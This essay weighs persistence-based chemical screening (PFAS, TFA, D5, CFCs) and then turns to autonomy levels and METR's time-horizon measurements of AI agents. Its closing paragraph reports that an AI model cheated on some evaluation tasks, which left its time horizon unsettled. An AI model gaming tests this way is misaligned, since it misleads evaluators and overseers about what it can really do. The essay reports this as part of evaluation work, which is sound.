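The result depends heavily on how the harmful level is distributed, as other assumptions show:

| Assumption about the harmful level | Chance of exceeding it at 10 ng per litre | Chance at 6,000 ng per litre |
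|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in each of the six powers of ten | 17% | 63% |
| The same, but half of such chemicals are harmless at any level in the range | 8% | 31% |
| Bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 1,000 ng per litre, with a standard deviation of one power of ten | 2% | 78% |
| The same bell curve, centred on 100,000 ng per litre | 0.003% | 11% |
| Equally likely at every concentration, rather than in every power of ten | 0.001% | 0.6% |

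The chance goes up in every row, so the argument gives a sound reason to rank chemicals by expected concentration. It does not show that the chance is high, since in the last row the chance is still below 1 per cent after a 600-fold increase. Even incomplete toxicity data are therefore useful. If similar chemicals have proved harmless at 10,000 nanograms per litre, an assessor has reason to prefer one of the less alarming assumptions.

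The table considers only one possible effect. If a chemical had three independent possible effects, each distributed as in the first row, the chance of at least one occurring would rise from 42 to 95 per cent. Cousins and colleagues argue that the number of possible effects is infinite, which would raise the chance further, though most of those effects may be extremely unlikely.

A 600-fold increase in emissions of a short-lived chemical would change the odds by the same amount. The difference between the two chemicals appears after somebody discovers the harm.

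### Option value

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Being able to reverse a decision is valuable if new information might later change it.

Suppose two chemicals do the same job, one short-lived and the other with a half-life of 2,000 days. These figures are also illustrative. Each has a 10 per cent chance of proving harmful. In that case the damage will have reached €20 million a year by the time scientists discover it, and the government will ban the chemical immediately. Damage from the short-lived chemical then stops almost at once. Damage from the persistent one declines along with its concentration, and the total after the ban is

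annual damage × half-life / ln 2 = 20 × 5.5 / 0.693 ≈ €158 million

There is only a 10 per cent chance of bearing this cost, so being able to stop is worth about €16 million at the time of the choice. Choosing the short-lived chemical would be reasonable if it cost up to €16 million more over its lifetime or performed worse by that amount. If the persistent chemical saved €30 million, it would still be the better choice. With a half-life of 20 years, however, being able to stop would be worth about €58 million, and the short-lived chemical would be better. The calculation ignores clean-up, gives future damage the same weight as present damage and assumes that damage is proportional to concentration.

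A restriction also preserves options. A government can lift it if the chemical turns out to be safe, but cannot take back a persistent chemical that companies have already released. If the chemical was safe, society will have lost its benefits for the years the restriction was in place.

Being able to reverse exposure doesn't help if nobody discovers the harm, because people will keep using the chemical. It also helps little if users cannot give the chemical up, a problem that Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026) call lock-in in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*. The harm often becomes visible only after heavy use, when many industries depend on the chemical and resist the cost of change. PFOA was on the market for 75 years before experts officially identified it as a human carcinogen in 2024. Lock-in can also affect short-lived chemicals, so large-scale use can make exposure hard to end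 even when the molecule breaks down quickly.

Stopping exposure also does not always undo the injury. In *Chemicals of Global Concern*, Backhaus, Scheringer and colleagues (2020) point out that a toxic effect can persist, or appear long after exposure has ended. They therefore count chemicals that disrupt hormones or damage the nervous system as being of global concern, along with persistent ones. A rule based only on persistence would miss a short-lived chemical that permanently harms children's brains.

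### Inert materials and the choice of examples

Like the REACH criteria, the proposal by Cousins and colleagues covers only organic chemicals. This avoids the objection that sand, water and nitrogen also persist, but it does not explain why these materials are different. A better answer is that living things already encounter so much sand and nitrogen that human releases hardly change their exposure, whereas all exposure to a new synthetic compound comes from human releases.

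Inert substances can also cause harm. CFCs reach the ozone layer because they are too stable to break down lower in the atmosphere. Marine animals die from swallowing plastic debris or getting tangled in it, though regulators have traditionally treated many plastics as a low concern because their large molecules do not easily enter living cells. Cousins and colleagues think the P-sufficient approach may suit synthetic polymers, which they left out of their main analysis.

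The historical evidence for the approach is less convincing. Cousins and colleagues argue that many known highly persistent chemicals have caused serious damage, so others very probably will too, and regulating them is therefore prevention, not just precaution. But PCBs, CFCs and PFAS are well known largely because they caused damage. A persistent chemical that did no harm would be much less likely to become a case study.

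To estimate how often persistent chemicals cause harm, researchers would need a list of them compiled without regard to their effects. Thirty known harmful chemicals would be 60 per cent of a list of 50, but only 3 per cent of a list of 1,000. The points about build-up and slow recovery don't depend on this rate, because they follow from the half-life. But without a known rate, the case for regulation is still precautionary.

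### When stability is useful

Companies often choose persistent chemicals for their stability. An internal document from 3M, a major PFAS manufacturer, called stability one of the most desirable properties of fluorochemicals for many applications, but acknowledged that it means persistence in the environment. Klöpffer notes that industry used PCBs where it needed chemical stability and protection against explosions. A rule against persistence can therefore take away a property that users need.

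Chemists can sometimes make a molecule easier to break down without losing its useful property. After foam appeared on rivers, West Germany banned detergents that microbes could not degrade. Manufacturers replaced the main detergent compound with a similar one that does degrade, and water pollution fell.

In other cases a different process removes the need for the chemical. Scheringer and colleagues report that chrome platers can operate their baths under reduced pressure instead of adding PFOS to suppress mist, and that builders can use fibreglass in place of foam insulation made with fluorinated gases. Where no such solution exists, the essential-use test allows the chemical to stay, but a use that fails the test may still have benefits that people would lose.

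### Regrettable substitution

A ban on one harmful substance can lead companies to adopt another that turns out to be as bad or worse, a problem called regrettable substitution. One of the mining industry's substitutes for PCBs was another mixture of chlorinated compounds. Klöpffer reports that researchers soon found it in fish, at up to 14.5 milligrams per kilogram of edible flesh.

Dosunmu and colleagues describe the same pattern among PFAS. After regulators and manufacturers began to phase out PFOS and PFOA, companies introduced PFAS with shorter carbon chains. Many of these are less toxic and build up less in living things, but they are still persistent and mobile, and products often need larger amounts of them to perform as well. Dosunmu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to regulators assessing PFAS one at a time.

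These examples support screening by persistence, since a limit on half-lives would have applied to the replacements as well as the originals. Under a rule that requires proof of toxicity, a replacement can look safer than the original simply because nobody has studied it. Regulators can also restrict a whole family of chemicals, as the EU's proposed PFAS restriction would.

A persistence rule also creates a risk that companies will choose a short-lived substitute that is more toxic or more flammable. Such a substitute is more likely to do its damage near the source, and exposure ends soon after releases stop, but a leak could still kill a worker. Cousins and colleagues present their approach as an addition to ordinary risk assessment, which would have to address this problem.

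### How much to spend

Persistence alone does not show how much society should pay to avoid exposure. The precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against serious threats before the science is certain, also does not specify how much caution to take or at what price. Müller-Herold considered this the principle's main weakness and proposed temporal and spatial range as a way to make it more precise.

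A regulator with a fixed budget can use these measures to prevent as much exposure as possible, since the total future exposure from each tonne released grows in proportion to the half-life. The measures are not enough to decide how large the budget should be, because preventing exposure has no benefit if the substance is harmless. The option-value calculation cannot settle this on its own either, because it requires a probability of harm and an estimate of the damage.

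Scientists have a similar dispute over the planetary boundary for synthetic substances. One group set the boundary at zero for any substance that nobody has fully assessed. In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026) reply that a limit of zero is unattainable and ignores the benefits of these substances. They propose "operational precaution", which tolerates a workable amount of uncertainty.

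The essential-use test avoids the need to put a price on harm when a use has little value or a cheap alternative exists, but it helps little when giving up a chemical would be expensive. Persistence alone is therefore a good reason for inexpensive measures, such as controlling emissions and ending trivial uses. A costly ban needs at least a rough estimate of the harm it would prevent.

### Trifluoroacetic acid

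Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is a current test of the argument. It is a very persistent PFAS that forms when certain refrigerants and pesticides break down. Scientists raised concerns about its persistence while its known toxicity was still low.

Scheringer and colleagues describe early signs of TFA's stability. In research from around 1970, an enzyme removed the fluorine from a related compound with one fluorine atom, but TFA, which has three, did not break down this way.

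Efforts to replace CFCs then made TFA more common. The first replacements, HCFCs, contain hydrogen, so they can react and break down in the lower atmosphere. Müller-Herold gives half-lives there of 60 to 400 years for several CFCs and 1.6 to 7.8 years for two HCFCs. Müller-Herold called the switch to HCFCs a partial success, because the new gases mostly stayed out of the ozone layer but still spread around the world, and their breakdown products fell with the rain, with largely unknown effects. A 1995 paper by Schwarzbach had identified TFA as one of these products. HCFCs and a later group of replacements, HFCs, also proved to be powerful greenhouse gases. Their successors, HFOs, also break down into TFA.

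In 2019, Cousins and colleagues named TFA as a persistent chemical whose known toxicity was relatively low. They argued that regulators should consider restricting it anyway, because it could spread widely and keep building up before anyone discovered an effect.

Germany submitted a proposal to classify TFA to ECHA in May 2025. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment unanimously adopted its opinion at a meeting on 1–5 June 2026, according to ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026), a notice from Italy's environmental research institute. The committee recommended placing TFA in both of the new mobility classes, PMT and vPvM, and also labelling it a category 1B reproductive toxicant, as Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification of forever chemical TFA* (2026) reports.

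The finding on reproduction rests on animal studies, according to Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant*. The hazard code that BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, gave TFA means that the chemical may damage the unborn child and is suspected of damaging fertility.

In July 2026 the European Food Safety Authority published an opinion on safe intake levels for trifluoroacetic acid, relying on a study of reproduction in rats. AGES, Austria's food safety agency, explains on its page *Trifluoroacetic acid* that authorities can now derive a tolerance level from this assessment.

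ECHA's opinion is only a recommendation and does not withdraw any product from the market. The European Commission has to amend the EU's classification law to make the classification binding. The campaign group PAN Europe, however, argues in *Confirmed* that governments are already legally obliged to ban all PFAS pesticides and other substances that release TFA.

The new findings support the premise that a chemical can seem to have low toxicity because nobody has yet found its effects, but they do not show that current levels of TFA are harming people. The German authorities told Agence Europe that their proposal concerned TFA's intrinsic danger, not the actual risk to health, which also depends on other factors (*German authorities want to classify trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) as toxic to reproduction*). TFA is only one case, and it received close attention partly because it was accumulating,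 so it is weak evidence of how often persistent chemicals prove toxic.

The vPvM classification does not require evidence of toxicity, so the committee could have recommended it regardless of what the animal studies found. The classification would warn users about TFA but would not by itself limit the refrigerants and pesticides that produce it.

Acting early on refrigerants may not have to be expensive. The German Environment Agency notes in *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance* that hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air are commercially available as alternatives. Ammonia is toxic and hydrocarbons are flammable, but none of these alternatives leaves TFA behind. Switching to them could reduce new emissions quickly, though the TFA already in the environment would remain for a very long time.

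## How well the screens have sorted substances

A single substance such as trifluoroacetic acid cannot show how often screening gives the right answer. Regulators may pass a substance that later does harm, restrict one that would have done none, or make the right decision after the damage has begun. Nobody has measured how often each of these happens, because researchers can seldom find out whether a restricted substance would have been harmless, and few study the ones that passed. The evidence comes from well-known pollutants, a long dispute over a silicone, computer screenings of whole inventories and the EU's attempt to restrict PFAS as a group.

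### Three past cases under today's criteria

PCBs meet all the REACH criteria. Cousins and colleagues estimate that PCBs persist for years to decades on land and in water. Researchers found in the late 1960s that PCBs build up in Baltic food webs, and later observed reproductive damage in seals and white-tailed eagles. Evidence that PCBs could affect unborn children emerged only in the 1980s. An assessor today who had only the reassuring early figures on acute toxicity could still flag PCBs, because the vPvB category needs no toxicity data. But this is a weak test of the criteria, because the people who wrote them had PCBs in mind.

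A PBT screen would not have flagged chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). They last for decades to centuries in the air, but the two most common ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, have a log Kow of only about 2.5 and 2.2. The rule of thumb for fish, BCF ≈ 0.05 × Kow, gives bioconcentration factors of roughly 17 and 8, far below the REACH limit of 2,000. Their toxicity is also low, which is why refrigerator makers adopted them in place of gases that poisoned people when they leaked. Even proof that CFCs destroy ozone would not have changed the result, because the toxicity criterion in Annex XIII covers direct injury to living things, not damage to the atmosphere.

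A persistence-only rule would catch CFCs if it included a limit for air. The rough guide that Cousins and colleagues suggest, a half-life of more than six months in at least one medium, includes air. The EU's limits for very persistent substances cover only water, sediment and soil, so an assessor using them would need half-lives from media where CFCs spend little time.

Leaded petrol is a harder case. From the 1920s, fuel companies added tetraethyllead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Annex XIII covers the additive because it is an organic compound of a metal. But it would not count as persistent, because it burns in the engine and what escapes unburnt breaks down fairly quickly. The lead remains, because an element cannot break down. Assessments under Annex XIII include breakdown products, but not inorganic ones, and Cousins and colleagues also leave lead out of their proposal.

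Extending a persistence rule to the elements would not solve this, since iron and calcium last as long as lead. An assessor would need another way to tell them apart, such as toxicity or how much human releases add to natural exposure. Lead stands out on both, but better screening would have added little to what governments already knew. Workers making the petrol additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, yet Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021.

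| | PCBs | CFCs | Tetraethyllead | Lead from exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Years to decades | Decades to centuries in air | Breaks down | Permanent |
| Bioaccumulation in fish | High | Very low | Not decisive, since it is not persistent | Outside the criteria |
| Harm | Reproduction and development | Ozone loss, which the criteria do not count | Nerve damage | Nerve damage, especially in children |
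| REACH PBT or vPvB screen | Caught | Missed | Missed | Outside its scope |
| Persistence-only rule for organic chemicals | Caught | Caught, if it has a limit for air | Missed | Outside its scope |
| Rule based on known toxicity | Caught late | Missed | Caught | Caught |

### Why substances slip through

The screen misses CFCs because it also requires bioaccumulation, and lead because the criteria exclude inorganic substances. It nearly missed PFOS, whose main laboratory BCF was below the Stockholm limit, because the usual measure of bioaccumulation suited a different kind of chemical. None of these errors resulted from a wrongly measured half-life. Each condition required in addition to persistence is another reason the screen can miss a persistent pollutant.

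Without those conditions, the screens would miss fewer harmful long-lived organic chemicals, but they would still miss short-lived poisons. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal in 1984, reacts with water and soon disappears, yet it killed thousands of people. Such chemicals need controls on acutely toxic substances, which a persistence rule can supplement but not replace.

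The number of known misses is also a minimum, because a persistent substance whose effect nobody has thought to look for would still count as a success. CFCs became a case study because two chemists happened to ask what becomes of them in the upper atmosphere.

### D5: one substance, two verdicts

The most disputed positive result is for D5, a silicone fluid used in shampoos, deodorants and dry cleaning. D5 is closely related to D4, the silicone McLachlan used to show how a half-life in one medium can be misleading.

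In 2008, a Canadian government assessment concluded that D5 could harm the environment. Silicone producers objected, and the environment minister appointed a board of review of three scientists. In October 2011 the board found that D5 posed no danger to the environment. It accepted that D5 exceeded the legal threshold for persistence but concluded that D5 did not become more concentrated up food chains. It also judged that neither current nor expected future uses would lead to harmful concentrations of D5 in air, water, soil or sediment. The government then dropped its plan to regulate D5.

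The EU reached the opposite result from much of the same evidence. D5 lasts far longer in sediment than the limit of 180 days, and its BCF in fish is over 5,000, so ECHA's Member State Committee concluded in 2015 that it is vPvB. Under EU law, that finding rules out the argument that concentrations will stay below a safe level. The EU added D5 to its list of substances of very high concern in 2018. Since 31 January 2020, wash-off cosmetics such as shampoo may not contain 0.1 per cent or more of D5. In 2024 the EU extended the restriction to other consumer products, including, from June 2027, cosmetics that stay on the skin.

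The Stockholm Convention does not list D5. The European Commission has considered nominating it together with D4 and a third silicone, D6, and the industry opposes this.

The two sides disagree about one fact, whether D5 concentrations rise with each level of the food web. Researchers found that they did in Lake Mjøsa in Norway, with a trophic magnification factor of about 2.3, while studies of other waters found a decrease. But most of the dispute is about what an assessor has to show. The Canadian board asked whether D5 would cause harm at the levels it could reach, and the EU asked whether D5 exceeded two limits.

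D5 may be a false alarm, but the lack of a known effect cannot show whether it is, because the vPvB category exists to catch substances whose effects are unknown. A better reason for doubt is that most D5 evaporates and breaks down in the air within days or weeks, so most of the exposure would end soon after a ban. The case for control is strongest for shampoo, which carries D5 down the drain and into sediment, where it lasts for years, and weaker for deodorant, from which nearly all the D5 escapes to the air. The EU's decision to restrict wash-off products first fits this difference better than the vPvB label, which is the same for every use.

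### Screening whole inventories

Two studies from 2012 covered most organic chemicals in commercial use and estimated how many a screen would flag. Both used software that predicts a chemical's properties from its structure, because measurements exist for very few of these chemicals.

In *How many persistent organic pollutants should we expect?*, Scheringer, Strempel and colleagues compared 93,144 chemicals with the Stockholm criteria for persistence, bioaccumulation, long-range transport and toxicity. They found that 510, or about 0.5 per cent, exceeded all four. The treaty then covered 22 chemicals or groups. Nearly all of the 510 contained chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Only ten were high-volume chemicals, but companies had pre-registered 249 of the 510 for sale in the EU. When the team allowed for errors in the predicted properties, the total ranged from 190 to 1,200.

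Strempel, Scheringer and colleagues, in *Screening for PBT Chemicals among the "Existing" and "New" Chemicals of the EU*, applied the REACH limits to about 95,000 chemicals and identified around 3 per cent, nearly 3,000, as potential PBT substances. They also screened 2,781 chemicals that had come onto the EU market after 1981, when companies already had to notify the authorities and supply test data. Of these, 5 per cent were potential PBT substances, so the notification rules had evidently not steered companies away from them. The predicted half-lives contributed more to the uncertainty in the results than the predictions of bioaccumulation or toxicity did.

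Persistence is therefore the property that matters most to the argument for early action and the one assessors know least about. The 2012 studies gave every chemical a result, so their lists are complete but include many guesses. Arp and Hale, in their later screening for mobile substances, left most structures unclassified because the data were poor.

An illustrative calculation shows how many of those guesses could be wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of 90,000 chemicals, or 900, really are PBT. The software correctly identifies 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

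- correct flags: 900 × 0.80 = 720
- wrong flags: 89,100 × 0.02 = 1,782
- share of flags that are correct: 720 / 2,502 ≈ 29 per cent

Most of the flagged chemicals would not be PBT, even though the software classifies 98 per cent of all chemicals correctly, because PBT chemicals are so rare. The software would also have missed 180 PBT chemicals. A list like this is useful for deciding what to test next, since a flagged chemical is 29 times as likely to be PBT as one picked at random, but it would be a poor basis for a ban without further measurements.

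The calculation counts a flag as correct if the chemical has the predicted properties. It does not measure whether such a chemical causes harm at the levels people and wildlife encounter, which is what the two sides dispute about D5. No inventory study can measure that, because it would require effects data for thousands of untested substances.

### The trouble with fixed limits

Many errors occur close to the limits. Some ecotoxicologists object to the EU's rule that a pesticide substance over the PBT limits cannot be approved at all. The Canadian scientists who helped develop such limits in the 1990s called for experts to use their judgement and weigh all the evidence rather than treat the limits as final, particularly for substances close to them.

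Critics first complain that the law sets a limit in days without explaining how to derive the half-life to compare with it. Suppose a company tests a pesticide in five soils and finds half-lives of 20, 30, 45, 90 and 150 days, and the limit is 120. The pesticide is persistent by the highest value, but not by the median of 45 days or the geometric mean of 52 days. If regulators always use the highest value, a company that runs more tests is more likely to fail, which discourages testing.

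A substance may also exceed a limit in one place and fall below it in another. The half-life of the insecticide chlorpyrifos in water is about 100 days at 15 °C and 10 days at 35 °C. Animals break down pyrethroids, a group of insecticides, before they can build up in fat, although their high Kow suggests that they would.

The limit for toxicity has a different problem, because farmers use less of a more potent pesticide. Take two hypothetical products:

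| | Pesticide X | Pesticide Y |
|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration without a long-term effect | 0.005 mg per litre | 0.05 mg per litre |
| Toxic under the limit of 0.01 mg per litre? | Yes | No |
| Amount used | 10 g per hectare | 1,000 g per hectare |
| Water that one hectare's dose could bring to the no-effect level | 2 million litres | 20 million litres |

Pesticide X fails the test and Pesticide Y passes, although a hectare's dose of Y could contaminate ten times as much water.

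These criticisms are sound for pesticides, because the law already requires companies to supply several good studies of each one. They are less useful for industrial chemicals, most of which have no measured half-lives to average. A fixed limit is also quick and predictable, whereas weighing all the evidence takes time and expertise and gives companies more to dispute. The harm from a wrong result depends on what the result is used for, so a crude limit is acceptable for requiring more testing, but a ban needs a closer look at substances near the limit.

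### The EU restriction on PFAS

The EU is considering a ban on PFAS as a group, largely on the ground that none of them fully breaks down. Authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed the restriction under REACH in January 2023. It covers more than 10,000 substances, according to *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Halleux, 2026).

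The proposal defines PFAS by structure, as substances with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom. The five authorities left out a few subgroups that fit this definition but degrade completely. National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026) explains that these subgroups do not share the concern about high persistence. The PFAS that the ban still covers are all either very persistent or turn into substances that are.

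Assessing PFAS one at a time would be impractical. Halleux reports that health data exist for fewer than 50 of them, less than half a per cent of those in the proposal. A group ban also prevents the regrettable substitution that followed earlier restrictions on single PFAS.

#### Terms and exemptions

The ban would apply to manufacture, use and sale 18 months after the law takes effect. The limits for products would be 25 parts per billion for any single PFAS, 250 parts per billion for the sum of PFAS and 50 parts per million for the total including polymers. Uses without a ready substitute would get more time:

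- Five years where companies are developing alternatives that will not be available when the restriction begins.
- Twelve years where research has not identified an alternative, or where certifying one would take more than five years.

Spare parts, second-hand goods and recycled materials would have their own exemptions. Manufacturers could keep supplying PFAS for the exempted uses if they met emission limits. The proposal leaves out the active ingredients of medicines, pesticides and biocides because other laws cover them.

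#### Which harms the committees relied on

Two ECHA committees examined the proposal. One, the Committee for Risk Assessment, adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026, according to *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, a presentation by ECHA official de la Flor Tejero (2026). The committee confirmed hazards including persistence, bioaccumulation, mobility and certain health effects, and found that existing rules do not control emissions well enough. CDX, a regulatory news service, reports that the committee also cited long-distance transport, contamination of soil and groundwater, cancer and reproductive harm.

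Persistence, bioaccumulation and mobility are amplifiers, while cancer and reproductive harm are injuries that researchers have linked to particular PFAS. The five authorities also mention toxicity to wildlife and a contribution to global warming in their proposal, although these concerns do not apply equally to every substance. The restriction's scope follows from persistence, but the argument for it relies heavily on injuries from a few well-studied PFAS, so it is not a pure example of the P-sufficient approach.

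The committee treated PFAS as having no safe threshold, as EU law already does for PBT and vPvB substances, so it counted any release as potentially harmful. It could therefore use emissions as a measure of risk without a no-effect level for each of the 10,000 substances.

Fluoropolymers, the solid plastics in non-stick pans and industrial seals, come closest to a test of persistence alone. The committee acknowledged that evidence of their mobility, bioaccumulation and toxicity is limited. It argued that their whole life cycle matters, because making and disposing of them releases other, non-polymeric PFAS, and it did not claim that persistence was enough by itself. If a factory captured all of those releases, the case against its product would depend much more on persistence.

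#### Costs and the final opinion

The risk committee generally considered a full ban more effective than one with exemptions, but made an exception for some protective equipment that workers need. But the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis, in its draft opinion of 10 March 2026, found the costs of a full ban out of proportion to its benefits, partly because some uses have little prospect of a substitute. It preferred a ban with exemptions for uses where the costs of a ban to society exceed the benefits.

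The socio-economic committee found that the five authorities had not justified the proposal's exemptions without a time limit for medicines, pesticides and biocides. The law firm Covington expected the committee's recommendations to produce a significantly stricter restriction than the original proposal (*ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban*, 2026). Both committees wanted better control of emissions from exempted uses. The risk committee recommended labels, monitoring and a management plan for each industrial site, but the socio-economic committee could not establish whether these measures were worth their cost.

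The consultation on the draft drew 3,511 comments, more than 1,000 of them from Germany and about 600 from Japan. According to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), environmental groups wanted few exemptions, all with strict time limits. Halleux lists access to medical devices and the production of clean energy technology among industry's concerns.

The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, completing ECHA's evaluation, according to *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) by Blue Frog Scientific, a regulatory consultancy. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reports that the committee supports a ban with specific exceptions.

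#### What remains

The European Commission now has to draft the law, which is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). A committee of national governments must then approve it by a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of EU countries representing at least 65 per cent of the EU population. After that, the European Parliament and the Council each usually have up to three months to object.

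The Commission may also narrow the ban. In 2020 it promised to end all non-essential uses of PFAS. In its 2025 plan for the chemical industry, it talks of considering a ban in consumer uses such as cosmetics, food packaging and outdoor clothing, and of letting critical industrial uses continue under strict conditions until acceptable substitutes exist. Halleux describes this as a shift from the 2020 commitment.

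The authorities did not assess eight sectors, including printing, seals, machinery and military uses, until their 2025 update, and ECHA decided that evaluating them in detail would take it well past 2026. In its draft opinion, the socio-economic committee recommended a time-limited exemption for all assessed uses in these sectors until someone evaluates them in detail. This would partly move the burden of proof back to the regulator, because companies could keep using a very persistent substance while the authorities finish studying its use.

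The restriction cannot yet show how accurately a persistence rule sorts substances. Some of the 10,000 PFAS may be harmless at any level they would reach, so banning the whole group means accepting an unknown number of false alarms to avoid misses. The known costs make this easier to defend. A study for the Commission estimates that just four PFAS cause €39.5 billion in health costs a year, and that cleaning up PFAS pollution will cost between €330 billion and €1.7 trillion by 2050. But the health figure comes from four substances that the EU has already regulated, so it shows how expensive a miss can be but not how many of the untested substances would prove similarly harmful.

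### How much delay a screen can remove

The record on delay is poor, though some of it predates any screening. Cousins and colleagues give dates for the production and discovery of three groups of chemicals, which can be set beside the first treaty controls:

| | PCBs | CFCs | PFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production begins | 1929 | Late 1930s | Late 1940s |
| First reports in the environment or in people | Late 1960s | Mid-1960s to early 1970s | 1968, as organic fluorine in human blood |
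| Large-scale investigation | 1970s | 1970s | 2000s |
| First controls under a global treaty | 2001 | 1987 | 2009, for PFOS |
| Years from production to treaty | About 70 | About 50 | About 60 |

Some Western countries restricted PCBs in the late 1970s, but production continued elsewhere. Decades passed before anyone detected PCBs or CFCs in the environment. A persistence screen could remove most of this delay, because a laboratory can measure or estimate a chemical's half-life before a company sells it. Avoiding this delay is the main benefit of screening new chemicals.

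Screening does much less to shorten the time between a warning and a decision. The formal process for the PFAS restriction began in July 2021, when the five authorities registered their intention to propose it. They submitted the proposal in January 2023, and ECHA took almost four more years to evaluate it. If the EU adopts the law by the end of 2027, the general ban will begin in mid-2029, and some exemptions could last until about 2040. Enforcement may take longer still. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), a third of member states carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

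The Stockholm Convention works faster on each chemical but handles few at a time. Since the 2012 study found 510 candidates, its members have added 15 chemicals or groups, about one a year. Some of these listings cover many related compounds, but working through the candidates one by one at that rate would still take centuries.

Delay does the most damage with the substances these screens are meant to catch, because they keep building up while governments deliberate. How quickly companies can replace a substance also matters. Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after the first warning about ozone, and Cousins and colleagues note that companies quickly identified replacements. PFAS have far more uses, and much of the time since 2021 has gone into working out which of those uses can stop.

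## Autonomy, scale of deployment and irreversibility in AI systems

Chemical screens rely on properties that somebody can measure before anyone has found a harm. Three properties of AI systems might serve the same purpose:

- Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one.
- Scale of deployment is the number of people who use a system, the number of copies running at once and the number of actions they take.
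- Irreversibility is the extent to which people cannot undo an effect in reasonable time or at reasonable cost after they notice it.

A capability is something a system is able to do, such as write software that breaks into a bank's computers. Evaluators usually test for dangerous capabilities one at a time, as toxicologists test for tumours or infertility. Autonomy, scale and irreversibility can all change while capability stays the same. For example, the same model can draft one email for its user to check or send a million emails that nobody reads first.

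### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The car industry has a similar scale for driving automation.

Newer scales deal with AI agents, AI systems that can use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They name five levels after the user's remaining role and illustrate each with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

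| Level | User's role | Division of work | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports that the user opens |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
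| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user may have no way to take over | The agent asks which parts of the literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when something blocks it or an action needs approval | The agent asks for a password and for approval of the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

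The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. A high level on the scale therefore does not mean an agent could do much damage.

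The scale also doesn't always reflect human control. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent could rank at level 1 because a second agent directs its every step, even if no person sees any of those steps. That agent would be highly autonomous by the definition at the start of this section, which counts only approval by people.

Autonomy levels from different scales are not interchangeable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent leads the work.

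The line between levels 4 and 5 also doesn't always mark a difference in risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before it can earn money for itself is about as risky as one that needs none. Users who have stopped paying attention may approve everything.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", which finds the least help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and it ranks at level 5 if it reaches that rate. If it falls short, a person or another AI system gives it the help typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until it succeeds. But an agent with a better model may need less help and so move up a level, even if its owner still checks every step. The test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate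 from autonomy.

### What agents can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks that a model can finish without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

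chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If H is 2 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an 8-hour one.

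A horizon of 2 hours describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent works alone. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't show whether anyone would let the agent do such a task unsupervised.

In 2026, the best models began to exceed what METR's tasks could measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR warned in May that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

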